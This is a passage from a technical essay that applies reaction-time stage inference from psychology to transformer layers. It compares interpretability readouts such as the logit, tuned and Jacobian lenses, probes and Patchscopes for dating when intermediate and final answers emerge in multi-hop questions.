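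Sternberg's straight line does rule out a parallel search in which each comparison runs at full speed however many items there are. The average time to finish all the comparisons in such a search would be (1/*v*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), or 40, 60, 73 and 83 ms for one to four items, so the curve would flatten. Townsend concludes that a rising straight line is evidence of limited capacity but doesn't settle whether the search is serial, and that a flat line can be strong evidence of parallel processing.

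Some other designs better separate serial from parallel search. In one, every item on a display is a target, so a person can respond after finding the first. A serial search then takes the same time however many targets there are, but many parallel searches become faster with more targets, because the quickest of several comparisons usually finishes before a single one would. This test would still not distinguish the shared-capacity search above from a serial search, because the first of its *n* comparisons finishes at the rate *n* × *v*/*n* = *v*, the same as in a serial search.

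Townsend also describes tests that interrupt the search. A serial search that stops partway leaves at most one item partly processed, whereas a parallel search can leave several. Psychologists have to infer these partial states from the pattern of people's errors.

Additive factors can also help distinguish serial from parallel processes. Suppose two processes run in parallel and the person can respond only when both have finished. If each takes 100 ms in its easy version and 150 ms in its hard version, the total is 100 ms when both are easy and 150 ms otherwise. The contrast is 100 − 150 − 150 + 150 = −50 ms, because making the second process harder adds no time when the first is already hard. Townsend reports a proof that independent parallel processes of this kind always produce a negative contrast, so additivity is evidence against them.

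Many tasks combine serial and parallel work. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) extended Sternberg's method to such tasks by borrowing the idea of a critical path from project scheduling. This path is the sequence of stages whose durations add up to the total time. As Smith and Little explain, two factors that affect different stages have additive effects only if both stages are on the critical path. Otherwise the factors interact, even though the stages are separate.

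### Cascades and alternate pathways

In Sternberg's model, each stage finishes before it passes anything on. In 1979, James McClelland proposed the cascade, in which each process continuously passes its partial results to the next. Robidoux and Besner (2017), in *Reading Aloud*, compare it to water flowing down a flight of stairs. McClelland showed that a cascade can produce additive effects on mean times under certain conditions, even though all the processes are active at once and one might therefore expect every factor to interact with every other.

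A simple version shows how. Suppose that each process moves gradually towards the level of its input, and that a person responds when the last process reaches a fraction *q* of its final level. Let *S* be the time constant of the slowest process, which measures how sluggishly it reacts, and let *x* and *y* be the time constants of two faster ones. Once the faster processes have settled, the response time is approximately

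*t* ≈ −*S* [ln(1 − *q*) + ln(1 − *x*/*S*) + ln(1 − *y*/*S*)]

The terms for *x* and *y* are separate, so a factor that slows one of these processes adds the same delay whatever the speed of the other. With *S* = 100 ms, raising *x* from 20 to 40 ms delays the response by about 29 ms for any value of *y*. A factor that slows the slowest process changes *S*, which appears in every term, so it interacts with factors that slow the other processes.

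In later models, activation also flows backwards, so recognising a word helps a reader recognise its letters. According to Robidoux and Besner, no one has shown that such models reliably produce additive effects. They also discuss an experiment in which people read words aloud. When the list contained only real words, making the print harder to see slowed rare words more than common ones. When the list also contained made-up words, the effects of print clarity and word frequency on the same real words became additive. Robidoux and Besner suggest that people may switch between cascaded and staged processing depending on the context. If so, even a sound inference about stages applies only to the conditions of the experiment it came from.

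Additivity can also arise when no single trial involves both processes. Suppose people reach the answer by one of two routes, using each on half the trials. One factor changes only the first route's time, from 400 to 500 ms, and the other changes only the second's, from 600 to 700 ms. The four mean times are then 500, 550, 550 and 600 ms, and the contrast is zero. Roberts and Sternberg examined this alternate-pathways model in 1993 and compared it with stage and cascade models.

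Comparing the full distributions of reaction times, rather than only their means, can distinguish these explanations. With two routes, trials from the two matching conditions (easy–easy and hard–hard) take 400, 500, 600 or 700 ms, and so do trials from the two mixed conditions. With two stages of fixed duration that produce the same means, trials from the matching conditions take 500 or 600 ms, but trials from the mixed conditions all take 550 ms.

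Roberts and Sternberg call this comparison the mixture test. Their summation test instead adds pairs of times, one from each of the two conditions, and checks a property that independent stages should have. In four experiments, on detection, identification, classification and overlapping tasks, the tests supported stages and went against both alternatives. Researchers can therefore sometimes identify stages from reaction times, but not from four means alone.

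### The dispute over what additivity implies

Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, argued that psychologists should not infer separate stages from additivity. Their example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word. People respond more slowly when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in green, and when the colour is pale. In an earlier experiment with colleagues, Stafford and Gurney had found these two effects to be additive.

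They then simulated the task with two versions of a widely used model, one with separate stages and one with a single continuous process. Stafford described the results in a blog post, *It isn't simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (idiolect, 2012). Both versions could produce either additive effects or interactions without a change in their basic design. Stafford called it a logical fallacy to infer separate stages from additive effects just because separate stages can produce them.

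Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that he had never claimed that it did. Additivity supports the hypothesis of stages, as any successful prediction supports the theory behind it, but researchers still need further tests to rule out competing explanations. He also argued that every model known to produce additivity, including cascades and alternate pathways, contains distinct processes that each respond to only one of the factors. These models weaken the evidence that the processes happen one after another, but not the evidence that they are distinct.

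Sternberg also disputed the simulation. If the effects were additive, the difference in time between neutral and matching words would be the same at every strength of colour. In Stafford and Gurney's single-process model, the difference was 2.15 units for the palest colour and between 1.00 and 1.25 for the other four. Stafford and Gurney also assumed that a pale colour slows reading the word as much as recognising the colour. Sternberg found this implausible because the contrast in brightness, which probably matters most for reading, had stayed the same. A second experiment had shown the word in white and the colour in a separate patch, with similar results.

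The two sides agree that additivity doesn't prove that stages exist. They disagree about whether a single process can really produce it, and Sternberg has the better case because the model's departures from additivity are large. But he concedes that two distinct processes may run at the same time, which matters most for hidden reasoning because serial reasoning requires one to follow the other.

### From milliseconds to layers

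When researchers apply stage inference to a transformer, they use depth in place of time, since layers follow a strict order, as moments do. They can also inspect each layer, including partial states that psychologists have to infer from errors. For the question about "Imagine", a psychologist would have only the time a person takes to say "Yoko Ono", whereas an interpretability researcher can look for Lennon at each layer.

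A transformer has no response time in the psychologist's sense. Gemma 3 1B puts every token through all 26 layers, whether it is naming the performer of "Imagine" or the performer's spouse. Subtracting one layer count from the other, as Donders did with reaction times, therefore always gives zero.

Researchers therefore use the emergence depth, the first layer at which a given readout produces the answer. A readout is any method that turns a hidden vector into words or labels. A reaction time ends when the person responds, but emergence depth depends on which readout the researcher chooses and how clearly they require the answer to appear. Researchers have compared changes across layers with human reading and response times, but a correlation would not mean that a layer is a unit of time.

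The difference between two emergence depths is hard to interpret. Psychologists ask people to respond as quickly as they can without making mistakes, and assume that people waste no time. Ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to form its answer in as few layers as possible, because it rewards the right next token regardless of the layer at which the answer formed. If Lennon emerges in layer 9 and Yoko Ono in layer 15, the second lookup may have taken six layers, or it may have taken one, after five layers that did nothing relevant to the question. Assuming pure insertion is also no safer than it is with people, because the extra words "the spouse of" enter at the first layer and can change how the model identifies the performer.

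The additive factors method can fail even when the steps are serial. A researcher could vary how well known the song and the marriage are, and measure the layer at which the spouse emerges. Suppose the weights that store marriages are in layer 15. If a less famous song delays the performer from layer 9 to layer 12, the spouse still emerges at the same layer, because the model can't look up the marriage until layer 15 anyway. A wait hid the extra time for reading number words in the same way in Sigman and Dehaene's experiment. A model also has a fixed number of layers, a limit that people don't face. If two delays should add up to an emergence depth of 29, a model with 26 layers cannot show it.

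Another problem is that layers, unlike milliseconds, may not be equal units. Three layers near the bottom of the stack may change a vector much more or much less than three near the top. Counting layers is only one reasonable way to measure depth, and effects that are additive on that scale may interact on another.

The assumption that only one stage is active at a time does not hold for a transformer, which does much of its work in parallel and can keep several unfinished computations in a single vector. Lennon and Yoko Ono could therefore emerge at different layers because two lookups began together and one took longer. Each layer also runs whether or not an earlier process has finished, so a search for the spouse could begin while the evidence for Lennon is still building up. In this respect, a transformer is closer to a cascade than to Sternberg's stages.

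A model may also use alternate pathways, going through the bridge entity for some questions and taking a shortcut for others. An average over many questions could then suggest a two-step process that the model uses for only a few of them. The tests that Roberts and Sternberg used are hard to apply here because they rely on variation between repeated trials, and a transformer computes practically the same vectors each time it receives the same input. Any variation has to come from different questions, which can differ in much more than the factors under study.

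Layers also differ from stages in that a layer is a piece of machinery and a stage is a process. Sternberg stresses that stages are successive processes and do not correspond to separate pieces of machinery. The same machinery can serve more than one stage, as when a reader looks again at a letter after working out the rest of the word. Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, likewise describes stages as actions rather than the things that carry them out. One lookup may be spread over several layers, and a single layer may contribute to several lookups. In a looped transformer, the same layers could find Lennon on the first round and his wife on the second.

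Hidden serial reasoning requires a second process to use the result of the first. Even if researchers could show that the two processes happened in succession, that would not establish this dependence. Sternberg points out that some stages don't use the results of earlier stages. When someone looks for a particular shape on a crowded screen, for example, each comparison can follow the last without using its result. To test for dependence, a researcher has to change the vector that carries "John Lennon" and see whether the model still answers "Yoko Ono".

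## Reading an answer out of a layer and dating its appearance

Changing the readout, or the rule for when a word counts as present, can shift an emergence depth by several layers. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face tutorial, describes a small test of Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, on the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens readout showed "spider" only after layer 26, while another readout, the Jacobian lens, showed "spiders" at layer 21. The model did the same computation both times, so the difference comes entirely from the readout.

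### The logit lens

To score the vocabulary after the last layer, a model normalises the final vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by an output matrix. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same two operations to the vector from an earlier layer. If *h*ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and *W* is the output matrix, the readout is

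softmax(*W* norm(*h*ℓ))

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The final vector equals *h*ℓ plus everything the later layers add. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, point out that the logit lens treats these later additions as zero, so it shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ. They chose it because they wanted to know how close a vector already is to one that gives the answer directly.

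The method fails when an early layer holds an answer in a form that the output matrix can't read. Suppose a vector has only two numbers, an early layer records "Lennon" in the first, and the output matrix uses only the second to score him. The vector is (1, 0), and the logit lens gives Lennon a score of 0. If a later layer then adds 0.8 times the first number to the second, the vector becomes (1, 0.8) and his score rises. A researcher would conclude that the model identified Lennon in the later layer, although that layer only copied the result from the first number to the second.

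Real models show signs of this problem. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the statistics of hidden vectors differ more between layers that are further apart. The logit lens favours some tokens regardless of the input, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Lennon's late appearance under the logit lens would therefore be weak evidence that he was absent earlier.

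### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer. Leaving out the normalisation, the readout is

softmax(*W*(*A*ℓ *h*ℓ + *b*ℓ))

Training adjusts the matrix *A*ℓ and the vector *b*ℓ to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This corrects for changes in format between layers, but it also rewards a translation that predicts the final answer from clues before the model has computed it.

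*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One question leads through the planet Mars to the colour red. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The tuned lens showed "red" as its top word from 38% of the way up the stack, and "Mars" only at lower ranks. A researcher using only the tuned lens might conclude that the model had skipped the intermediate step.

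Gurnee and colleagues found that the learned matrix left the vector practically unchanged in roughly the first third of the layers. The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens in those layers only because of *b*ℓ. Since *b*ℓ is the same for every input, the improvement contains no information about the question.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden vectors. To look for the performer of a song, the researcher collects vectors from sentences about many songs, labels each with the right performer and trains the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe computes

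*ŷ* = softmax(*W*probe *h*ℓ + *b*probe)

with weights of its own instead of the model's output matrix. It can therefore find an answer in any format, as long as weighted sums of the vector's numbers reveal it. The researcher trains one probe per layer and notes the first layer at which the probe succeeds.

The probe may supply the answer itself. The vector for "Imagine" identifies the song from the start, so a probe could memorise which performer goes with each song and output Lennon at layer 1, before the model has identified him. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, that high accuracy may show only that the answer can be computed from the vector. More powerful probes with their own hidden layers make this ambiguity worse. The survey cites a finding that sufficiently complex mappings can make even a randomly initialised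 network appear to follow whatever procedure the researcher has in mind.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher gives every song a random performer, trains the same kind of probe on these false labels, and tests it on the same songs in new sentences. The language model can't have stored the random pairs, so the probe must have memorised any that it gets right. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

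selectivity = accuracy on true labels − accuracy on random labels

Suppose a probe predicts the true performer 90% of the time and the randomly assigned one 85% of the time. Its selectivity is only 5 points, so its accuracy is little evidence that the layer encodes the performer. If it got only 20% of the random labels right, its selectivity would be 70 points and the evidence would be much stronger. Testing the probe on songs left out of its training also helps, because it can't have memorised their performers. It could still infer the performer from other information in the vector, such as the song's decade or genre.

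### Patchscopes

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the language model itself to describe a vector. The researcher takes the vector from one run and inserts it into a second run, replacing one token's vector. The second prompt encourages the model to name what the inserted vector represents. In the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", for example, the inserted vector replaces the question mark's vector. If the model continues with "John Lennon", the researcher records a hit for the layer the vector came from. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled examples, and it can produce names of any length.

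But the second run may perform a lookup that the first run had not yet done. In a 26-layer model, a vector from layer 9 that replaces the output of layer 2 passes through 24 more layers. To explain the method, Barez and colleagues use the example of inserting the vector for "United Kingdom" into a prompt about largest cities, to see whether the model answers "London". That answer would show that the vector identifies the country, but not that it already contained London, because the second prompt asked for the city. Similarly, a vector that identifies only the song "Imagine" might make the second run produce "John Lennon".

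A researcher can test for this by inserting the first-layer vector for "Imagine", which contains little more than the word itself. If Lennon still appears in the output, the second run probably supplied the name. Patchscopes can also miss answers, because the inserted vector may be unlike anything the receiving layer normally handles, and the model may lose part of the vector's content.

Some researchers instead train a separate model to answer questions about vectors. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar input but makes it easier for the trained model to work out the answer itself, rather than reading it from the vector. Barez and colleagues report that such models can reconstruct the original prompt from the vector and reason from that, and that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and widespread.

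### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It starts from a vector's effect on what the model writes next or later. A Jacobian is a table in which each entry shows how much one output number changes when one input number changes slightly. For Gemma 3 1B, the table has 1,152 rows and 1,152 columns.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how the vector at layer ℓ and token *t* affects the final vectors at that token and at every later token *t′*. They averaged the results over a thousand ordinary texts of 128 tokens each:

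*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final,*t′* / ∂*h*ℓ,*t* over all texts and all *t′* ≥ *t*

The readout inserts this matrix into the logit lens:

softmax(*W* norm(*J*ℓ *h*ℓ))

If *J*ℓ left every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. In the two-number example, the matrix would include the 0.8 rise in the second number for each unit of the first, so applying the J-lens to the early layer would give Lennon.

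The averaging separates a vector's general tendency to make the model say a word from its role in one particular text. As the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the tuned lens fits a translation to the model's final result, so it captures what the model will probably have worked out by the end. A Jacobian instead measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further computation.

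One fixed matrix still only roughly approximates many layers whose effect depends on the context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the J-lens readout as an average over the model's possible future outputs and analyses the bias of this approximation. Their modified version was significantly better at finding the correct intermediate concepts, so the original misses some that are present.

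Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt that require a known intermediate concept absent from both the prompt and the predicted output. The J-lens found more of these concepts than the logit lens on all six. The advantage was modest on multi-hop questions and substantial on tasks such as multilingual prompts and the order of operations in arithmetic. The tuned lens did worst. A concept counted as found if it ranked high enough at any layer, so the comparison does not show that the J-lens dates concepts correctly.

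The J-lens also works only in some layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readouts made sense from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Below that range they were mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. An emergence depth of 38% may therefore only mark where the lens starts to work. *U-Space* (2026), which used the J-lens to study uncertainty in language models, also got its best results in the middle and late layers. It tried the R-Lens, a variant meant to read earlier layers more cleanly, and saw no improvement there.

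### Four rules for the same readout

Once a researcher has chosen a readout, the emergence depth still depends on the rule for a hit. Let *r*ℓ be the rank of the word in the readout at layer ℓ, where 1 is the top, and let *p*ℓ be its probability. Four common rules are:

- First hit: the smallest ℓ with *r*ℓ = 1.
- First stable hit: the smallest ℓ from which *r* = 1 at every layer to the end.
- Rank threshold: the smallest ℓ with *r*ℓ ≤ *k*, for example *k* = 10.
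- Probability threshold: the smallest ℓ with *p*ℓ ≥ *θ*, for example *θ* = 50%.

The following readout of "Yoko" in a 12-layer model is invented:

| Layer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 60 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 7% | 15% | 34% | 62% | 88% |

"Yoko" emerges at layer 6 by the rank threshold, layer 7 by the first hit, layer 10 by the first stable hit and layer 11 by the probability threshold. None of these is the true point of emergence, because the evidence for the word builds up gradually. Two studies of the same computation can report layers nearly half the stack apart if they use different rules.

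The stable-hit rule can't date an intermediate answer such as "Lennon". The last layers prepare the next token, so "Yoko" replaces "Lennon" as the top-ranked word before the final layer, and no layer meets the rule's condition. If a researcher dates the final answer by its stable hit and the intermediate answer by its first hit, the difference in rules alone makes the intermediate answer look earlier. In the invented readout, switching rules moves the same word by three layers.

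Many studies date the appearance of the model's own final prediction instead of a chosen word. The settling depth is the first layer from which the readout stays the same as, or close to, that prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. In an example from *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024), "toy" stays the top word from layer 44 on, "ball" stays second from layer 45, and "ribbon" stays third from layer 46.

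*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compares the whole set of probabilities with the final set. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions *p* and *q* are identical:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*)

Here *H* is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence falls below a fixed threshold. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each architecture, which makes it harder to compare depths across models.

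Models differ a lot in when they settle. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), which uses the stable top word, reports that 33% of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers in Llama 3.1 8B, against 85% in gpt-oss-20B. This could mean that gpt-oss-20B keeps computing for longer, or that its vectors take on the output format later. In the second case, the lens would show late settling even if the model had determined its output early.

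An answer can also emerge and then disappear. Curth and colleagues gave models chains of family relations and applied the logit lens at each layer. On chains of ten relations, the top word in Phi-4-Reasoning's middle layers was correct up to 50% of the time, but only 10% of the time at the last layer, where the model often predicted a blank line to fill in instead. They suspect this was partly because the prompts lacked the format the model had learned. A first-hit rule would assign many of these answers an emergence depth, whereas the settling depth would be that of the blank.

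Curth and colleagues also checked which of the 14 possible family words ranked highest, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. This rule can detect an answer while unrelated words still outrank it. But a random ordering of 14 words puts the right one first about 7% of the time, so the rule also produces more accidental hits.

### How false hits make answers look early

A first-hit rule is sensitive to accidents because it uses the earliest success and ignores everything after it. Suppose a researcher applies Patchscopes to a model with 32 layers. For each source layer, the researcher inserts the vector at each of the 32 layers of the second run and generates three texts each time, which gives 96 texts. Suppose also that a text mentions Lennon by accident only 0.1% of the time. If the texts are independent, the chance that a source layer shows at least one false hit is

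1 − 0.999^96 ≈ 9%

Now suppose that Lennon really becomes readable at layer 15. The 14 layers below it produce 14 × 96 = 1,344 texts, and the chance of at least one false hit among them is 1 − 0.999^1344, or about 74%. In most cases, the recorded emergence depth will be too low. If *q* = 0.999^96 is the chance that a layer shows no false hit, the average recorded depth is

1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^14 ≈ 8.3

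which is almost seven layers too early.

The error can also make answers that become readable at the same layer seem to emerge one after the other. Suppose "Yoko Ono" also becomes readable at layer 15, but appears by accident in only 0.01% of texts. Its average recorded depth is then 14.0. "Lennon" would seem to emerge nearly six layers earlier, as if the model had worked out the performer first and then the spouse.

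Real texts from the same vector resemble each other, so false hits would cluster in fewer layers than this calculation assumes. A researcher can estimate the rate of false hits directly by counting how often "Lennon" turns up in texts from unrelated questions. Requiring at least two hits among the 96 texts lowers the chance of a false date for a single layer from 9% to 0.4%, and the chance that any of the 14 early layers shows one from 74% to 6%. The stricter rule may also date some real answers later.

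### Long names and missing answers

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses score single tokens, but many names span several. If a researcher looks only for the first token of "John Lennon", any other John also counts as a hit. "Yoko" is much more distinctive, so the two names can have very different false-hit rates. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens showed "blackmail" only as "black". On 126 multi-hop questions, it found one-token intermediate answers well but did sharply worse as their length increased to four tokens.

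Their proposed remedy, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that end just before the word would appear. The researchers average the model's vectors at the ends of these passages and look for what distinguishes them from the vectors for other words. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the final answer too early, so a researcher who adopts it to handle long names may date the answer's appearance less accurately.

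Another error arises when a study averages only over successful readouts and so leaves out answers that never become readable. Suppose a model identifies the performer at layer 10 for 50 easy questions and at layer 20 for 50 hard ones. A readout that finds every performer gives an average of layer 15, while one that finds only the performers in the easy questions gives an average of layer 10. The second readout appears to detect performers five layers earlier only because it missed the hard ones. Comparisons between intermediate and final answers have the same problem if the two averages cover different questions. Researchers can avoid it by comparing both answers on the same questions and reporting the share of answers each readout had found by each layer, with failures counted in the total.

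### How the Jacobian lens has held up

Anthropic released code and an online demonstration with its research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), so other researchers could test the J-lens quickly. In an invited review in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Nanda reports that he and his students reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts instead of a thousand. He accepts that the J-lens works better than the logit lens, but expects many false positives and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

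*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) reports that its replication check passed on three open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The top readouts mixed meaningful words, such as "noun" and "pronoun", with meaningless fragments. The paper also used probes to test whether the J-lens directions show how concepts belong together, such as which entity fills which role, and the probes did no better with those directions than with randomly chosen ones. A readout that contains "Lennon" and "spouse" therefore doesn't show that the model is retrieving the name of Lennon's spouse.

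Another test used the J-lens on Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether the model had silently followed a hint. The lens raised no false alarms on control inputs, which counts against Nanda's prediction. But it did not beat a simple word-counting method by the margin the tester had set in advance.

The least favourable result for the J-lens comes from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, two much smaller and older models. An independent tester checked how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 texts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of the original 30 made almost no difference.

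The J-lens did win at 7 of the 11 layers when the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian matrix. But across all 60 texts, its top word was always one of the same nine generic filler tokens, such as commas. Common tokens often rank high whatever the text, so a good rank alone is poor evidence that a lens has read anything out of the layer.

Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens predicts the next token worst of the three lenses in Claude. They consider this an advantage, because a lens that anticipates the output tends to hide the intermediate steps. Their argument accounts for the next-token result in the GPT-2 test but not for the other results. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, and in GPT-2 medium it trailed by more on the distant tokens than on the nearest one. It should have had an advantage on the distant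 tokens, since the method averages over effects on later tokens. Nanda attributes most of its lead over the logit lens in Anthropic's comparison to these later effects.

The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less room for improvement. Gurnee and colleagues also studied only large models and left open whether small ones hold such intermediate concepts at all. More importantly, the GPT-2 test measured only how well each lens predicted the next token and later ones, not whether it could find a known intermediate concept. The test is good evidence that the J-lens predicts text poorly in small models, but weak evidence against using it to find Lennon in a large one. A fairer test would give GPT-2 two-step questions that it can answer and compare how often each lens finds the missing step.

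## Whether intermediate answers appear in earlier layers than final ones

Because information moves only upwards through the grid of tokens and layers, a model that identifies Yoko Ono by first identifying John Lennon must identify him in a lower layer. This suggests testing for such reasoning by finding the lowest layer at which each name becomes readable and checking whether Lennon's is lower.

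The rule applies to when the model computes each name, but the test measures when a readout can detect it. Lennon can become readable first even if the model doesn't use him to reach Yoko Ono, because parallel lookups can take different numbers of layers. Yoko Ono can also become readable first when the model did derive her from Lennon, if the readout missed him or nobody examined the column that held him. Even with a perfect readout, Lennon's absence from every lower layer would rule out that the model went through him, but his presence there would show only that it might have.

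### Two-hop questions in six models

Most later work on this test follows or disputes Biran and colleagues. After screening questions for shortcuts, they kept those that the model answered correctly and whose first half ("The performer of Imagine is") it could also complete. Sampling up to 100 questions for each type of bridge entity left them with 172 to 656 correctly answered questions per model.

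They applied Patchscopes at two tokens, the end of the source entity ("Imagine") and the end of the question ("is"). They inserted the vector from each layer into every layer of a second run, generated three texts each time, and recorded a hit if any text named the entity. The table gives the average layer of the first hit for correctly answered questions. The number in brackets is the share of questions that had a hit at any layer.

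| Model | Layers | Bridge at source entity | Bridge at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
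| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In all six models, the bridge emerges at the source entity before the answer emerges at the last token. The gap is 9.2 of 40 layers in LLaMA 2 13B, but only 3.6 of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. Biran and colleagues also looked for the layers where information moves between the two tokens, partly by blocking attention between them and checking whether the answer changed. In every model, the average layer of this transfer falls between the two emergence depths. This is consistent with the model identifying Lennon at "Imagine", moving that information to "is" and retrieving his wife's name there. But blocking attention shows only that the answer depends on some information at "Imagine", which could be about Lennon, Yoko Ono or the song itself.

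The readings at the last token fit this picture less well. If the model looked up Lennon's wife at "is", Lennon should become readable there in an earlier layer than Yoko Ono. But in LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models, the intermediate answer emerges later than the final one on average, by 4.5 layers in the 70B model. The model may still have worked serially. It could have found both Lennon and Ono at "Imagine" and passed only her name to the last token, or passed Lennon on in a form that Patchscopes couldn't decode. It could also have used a shortcut that the screening didn't catch.

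The two averages may also come from mostly different questions. In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes detected the bridge at the last token in 34% of questions and the answer in 71%, so the bridge's later average may not mean that it appears after the answer within any one question.

The choice of readout affects the measured layer by more than the gap between the two names. Biran and colleagues also recorded the first layer where the predicted word was the top word in the feed-forward network's output. In LLaMA 2 13B, this was layer 33.1 on average, about 16 layers after Patchscopes first detected the answer.

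The emergence depths only weakly support Biran and colleagues' suspicion that models fail when they identify the bridge too late. In four of the six models, the bridge emerged later when the model knew both facts but got the full question wrong than when it answered correctly. The delay was three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two models, LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge emerged slightly earlier. Biran and colleagues got stronger evidence by moving vectors from later layers back to earlier ones.

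### Longer chains in reverse order

Biran and colleagues expected longer chains to work similarly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* using MQuAKE, a dataset that contains questions with up to four hops and records each intermediate answer. A four-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was born. The intermediate answers are Lennon, Yoko Ono and Japan, and the final answer is Tokyo.

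Liu and colleagues used the same Patchscopes method on Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J 6B, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and one hop at a time. On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer emerged at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity did at the source entity. They call this layer-order inversion.

| Hops (Llama 3 8B) | First bridge at source entity | Final answer at last token | Questions with the answer first |
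|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues report no inversion for two hops, but that holds only on average. In 37% of individual two-hop questions, the final answer emerged before the intermediate one. Comparing the two answers within each question avoids averaging over different sets of questions. This comparison covers only the questions where Patchscopes found both answers, which were 258 of the 609 two-hop and 116 of the 275 four-hop questions.

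At the last token, the four-hop answers emerged in the reverse of their logical order. In Llama, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, the third bridge at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. GPT-J showed the same reversal, from 9.5 for the final answer to 13.0 for the first bridge. But in GPT-J the first bridge had already appeared at the source entity at layer 5.4, four layers before the final answer appeared at the last token, so GPT-J's averages show no reversal between the two tokens. Those averages come from only 42 four-hop questions.

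### Recall first, selection later

Liu and colleagues explain the reversal by proposing that models recall many related facts at once and select the answer later. The feed-forward networks in the early layers retrieve facts associated with the words so far. The whole question is available at the last token, so the facts retrieved there can include candidates for the final answer. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the information relevant to the answer. "Tokyo" could become readable early, before the model has identified Japan, because the question is about a capital and contains the word "Imagine".

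In this account, working through the hops is one of several paths that contribute to the answer:

P(answer) ≈ P(hops) × P(answer | hops) + P(direct recall) × P(answer | direct recall) + other paths

A researcher is likely to see the hops in order when the first term is large, but the answer can appear before the bridge entities when the second is large. Liu and colleagues compare direct recall at the last token to human intuition, because this recall may influence the final choice without being part of the step-by-step reasoning.

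They tested whether the models rely on this early information by running each question twice, once normally and once with random noise added to the source entity. They then replaced a single vector or layer output in the normal run with its counterpart from the noisy run and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. A fall shows that the replaced part carried information derived from the source entity, since the noise was added only there. It doesn't show whether that information was a bridge entity or the final answer.

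In GPT-J, replacing early-layer information at the last few tokens did more damage than replacing it at the source entity, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama, the last tokens mattered much less than the source entity. Liu and colleagues conclude that weaker models depend more on direct recall, but two models are little evidence for a trend.

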